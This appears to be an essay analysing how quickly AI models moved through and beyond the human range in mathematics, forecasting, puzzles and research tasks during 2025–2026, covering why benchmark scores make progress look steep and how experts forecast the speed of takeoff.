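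Progress probably sped up in spring 2026, but much less than the raw scores in the table suggest. In those scores, the odds of solving a problem rose ninefold in the eight months to March, then twelvefold in the next three months. But Epoch changed the test between the March and June results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June revision corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If models had no chance of getting credit for those 19 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro had really solved 18 of the other 29, and the odds rose only about 4.4-fold between March and June. The same correction gives an average rise of about 2.7-fold per three months before March.

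Epoch had also allowed models to use ten times as much text per problem from November 2025, because they increasingly reached the old limit. OpenAI, which paid for the test, had access to 28 of the 48 original problems. That access does not seem to have inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since the model solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the rest.

A single company's progress can look steeper than the whole field's. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best model was still below 10 per cent early in the year, when rivals had already reached at least 19 per cent. Anthropic's rise to 88 per cent was therefore partly catching up.

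### Beyond the best mathematicians

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, according to one of its researchers, the company had tried other major problems without success. In September an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.

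The following month OpenAI released solutions to 372 more problems, about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 it had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The company did not say which problems the agents failed to solve. Each solution took an average of about three hours' worth of computing, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

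On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. A computer has checked every step of the proof.

These results are clearly beyond what any mathematician had managed, but they do not show how often AI succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. The best public model in September therefore still failed on most research problems of this kind at that price. Since people had solved none of the 68, the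 low score does not put AI back inside the human range.

AI has improved less at explaining mathematics than at proving it. Several mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

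Machines took about five years to get from the children's word problems to the Riemann hypothesis. The span is 62 years if counted from 1964, when Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could already solve some school algebra problems written in simple English. The five-year figure covers a single method, language models, and the earlier decades were mostly a search for a method that worked.

The contrast with chess also shrinks when progress is measured by effort instead of time. If hardware doubled every two years, computing power grew about 24 million-fold during the 49 years that chess programs spent in the human range, or a little over seven tenfold increases. If the effective compute behind language models grew tenfold a year, it went through five tenfold increases during their five years in the human range in mathematics. These growth rates are rough, and the chess figure leaves out improvements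 in software. But they suggest that progress in mathematics was quick largely because companies increased their effort so fast, and only partly because the distance was short.

### Forecasting, puzzles and research work

Forecasting has a similar recent history. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to almost nothing a year later. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a lead of 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

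One might have expected bots that gained 20 points in a year to move about five points ahead in the next few months, but they stayed level. Two seasons are too few to show that bots have plateaued at human level. Chance also limits how well anyone can forecast, so it may not be possible to do much better than the professionals.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, depend heavily on how the test is run. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. With the adapted software, it also needed about half as many actions per level as people did.

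According to the test's organisers, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with adapted software and 70.3 per cent without it by November. AI passed the human level within six months when it used adapted software. Scores without that software rose by more than 60 points in six months but by fewer than eight in the next two or three months, and remained below the human level.

AI has improved more slowly at research work inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The odds of success therefore rose a little under threefold in seven months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, they rose 600-fold in 14 months, or about 24-fold per seven months.

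Success also varied by type of research work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. These tasks matter more for recursive self-improvement than Olympiad problems do, but they are less clearly defined, and staff choose which ones to give the agents. If staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the percentages understate the gain.

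AI models still get some questions wrong that people find very easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, each of which came from one that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, their average fell to 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

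Choosing questions that models had failed makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample. Still, the same generation of models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but sometimes misread a simple picture. Studies like those of AI Impacts, which date a crossing by a machine's best performance, would not count such mistakes. If entering the human range requires AI to be at least as reliable as an ordinary person at everything, AI has not yet fully entered it, although it passed the top of that range in parts of mathematics during 2026.

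### How a test can make steady progress look steep

People who design tests for AI usually choose questions that current models cannot answer. Suppose a model's ability rises from zero by one unit a month, and a new test has 100 questions spread evenly between difficulty 20 and difficulty 26. The model scores zero for 20 months, then reaches full marks in the next six. If the questions were spread evenly from 0 to 60 instead, its score would rise in a straight line for five years. The time a model takes to go from zero to full marks is the test's range of difficulty divided by the pace of progress, so scores on a narrow test will rise steeply even if progress does not accelerate.

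Once a test is saturated, it can't measure further progress. Designers usually replace it with a harder one, on which scores start near zero, and the cycle repeats. In mathematics, scores rose steeply on each test from school problems to FrontierMath, but together the tests cover five years.

Problems that people find much harder than others may be only slightly harder for a machine. Epoch AI wrote Tier 4 of FrontierMath as an exceptionally difficult addition to the three easier tiers. In June 2026 Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on Tier 4 and 87 per cent on the easier tiers. A machine can therefore start to do well on two tests at almost the same time, even if they are far apart on a human scale, and someone using that scale would see a leap.

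Indexes that combine many tests rise more smoothly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. Under the conversion used by Cunningham and colleagues, four points correspond to about a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. That is a good advance for one release, but far smaller than a jump from village idiot to Einstein. Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 65.7 to 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer.

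METR's measure has no ceiling at 100 per cent, because it records the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had reached about an hour for software tasks and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month of work (about 167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings. That would take a little over four years if the length doubles every seven months, or two and a half years if it doubles every four months, as METR saw in 2024 and early 2025. Either way, models would cross this range quickly without any break in the trend.

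But some of the steepness is real. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for over a century and a half, so it was not designed to be just beyond the models of 2025. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than a decade. When she suggested in August 2026 that AI might one day settle it, a colleague thought she was joking. OpenAI released a proof two months later. Steady progress on an index gave specialists little warning of when AI would reach the problems they cared about.

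### Forecasts of the remaining distance

Davidson estimated in 2023 that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as partial automation, and that AI would cross this gap in about three years. Effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year to do so. At tenfold a year, the crossing would take four years. The estimate is hard to check against the record, because nobody measures the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent covers only tasks of a certain length that its own staff chose to hand over.

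Later models focus on what happens once AI can do AI research. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought, gave about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating this research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

A July 2026 report from Epoch AI examined how far AI research can proceed in parallel, which Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a critical and overlooked factor in whether progress will run away. If research speed rose with the square root of the number of researchers, ten thousand copies of an AI researcher would work only a hundred times as fast as one. They might gain much less if each experiment also had to wait for the previous one to finish.

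Forecasters still draw different conclusions from the same year of progress. On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

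Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Much depends on whether mathematics is typical. Its answers are unusually easy to check, and OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly at research tasks. But bots caught up with professional forecasters in about a year, even though it takes months to find out whose forecasts were right.

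The record already contradicts the fastest version of the original argument, Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of AI that seems to cross the whole human range in about a month. GPT-4, released in March 2023, outscored most people on many written exams, and more than three and a half years later the best models were still superhuman at some work and unreliable at other work. Yudkowsky could reply that GPT-4 had the knowledge of an educated person but not the general intelligence of even a dull one, and that the month he described has therefore not yet begun. Shortly after its release, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get.

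Bostrom's more recent advice also allows for some time near human level. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Developers would have to recognise when they had reached AGI and stop there, which would be very difficult in a takeoff lasting minutes or hours.
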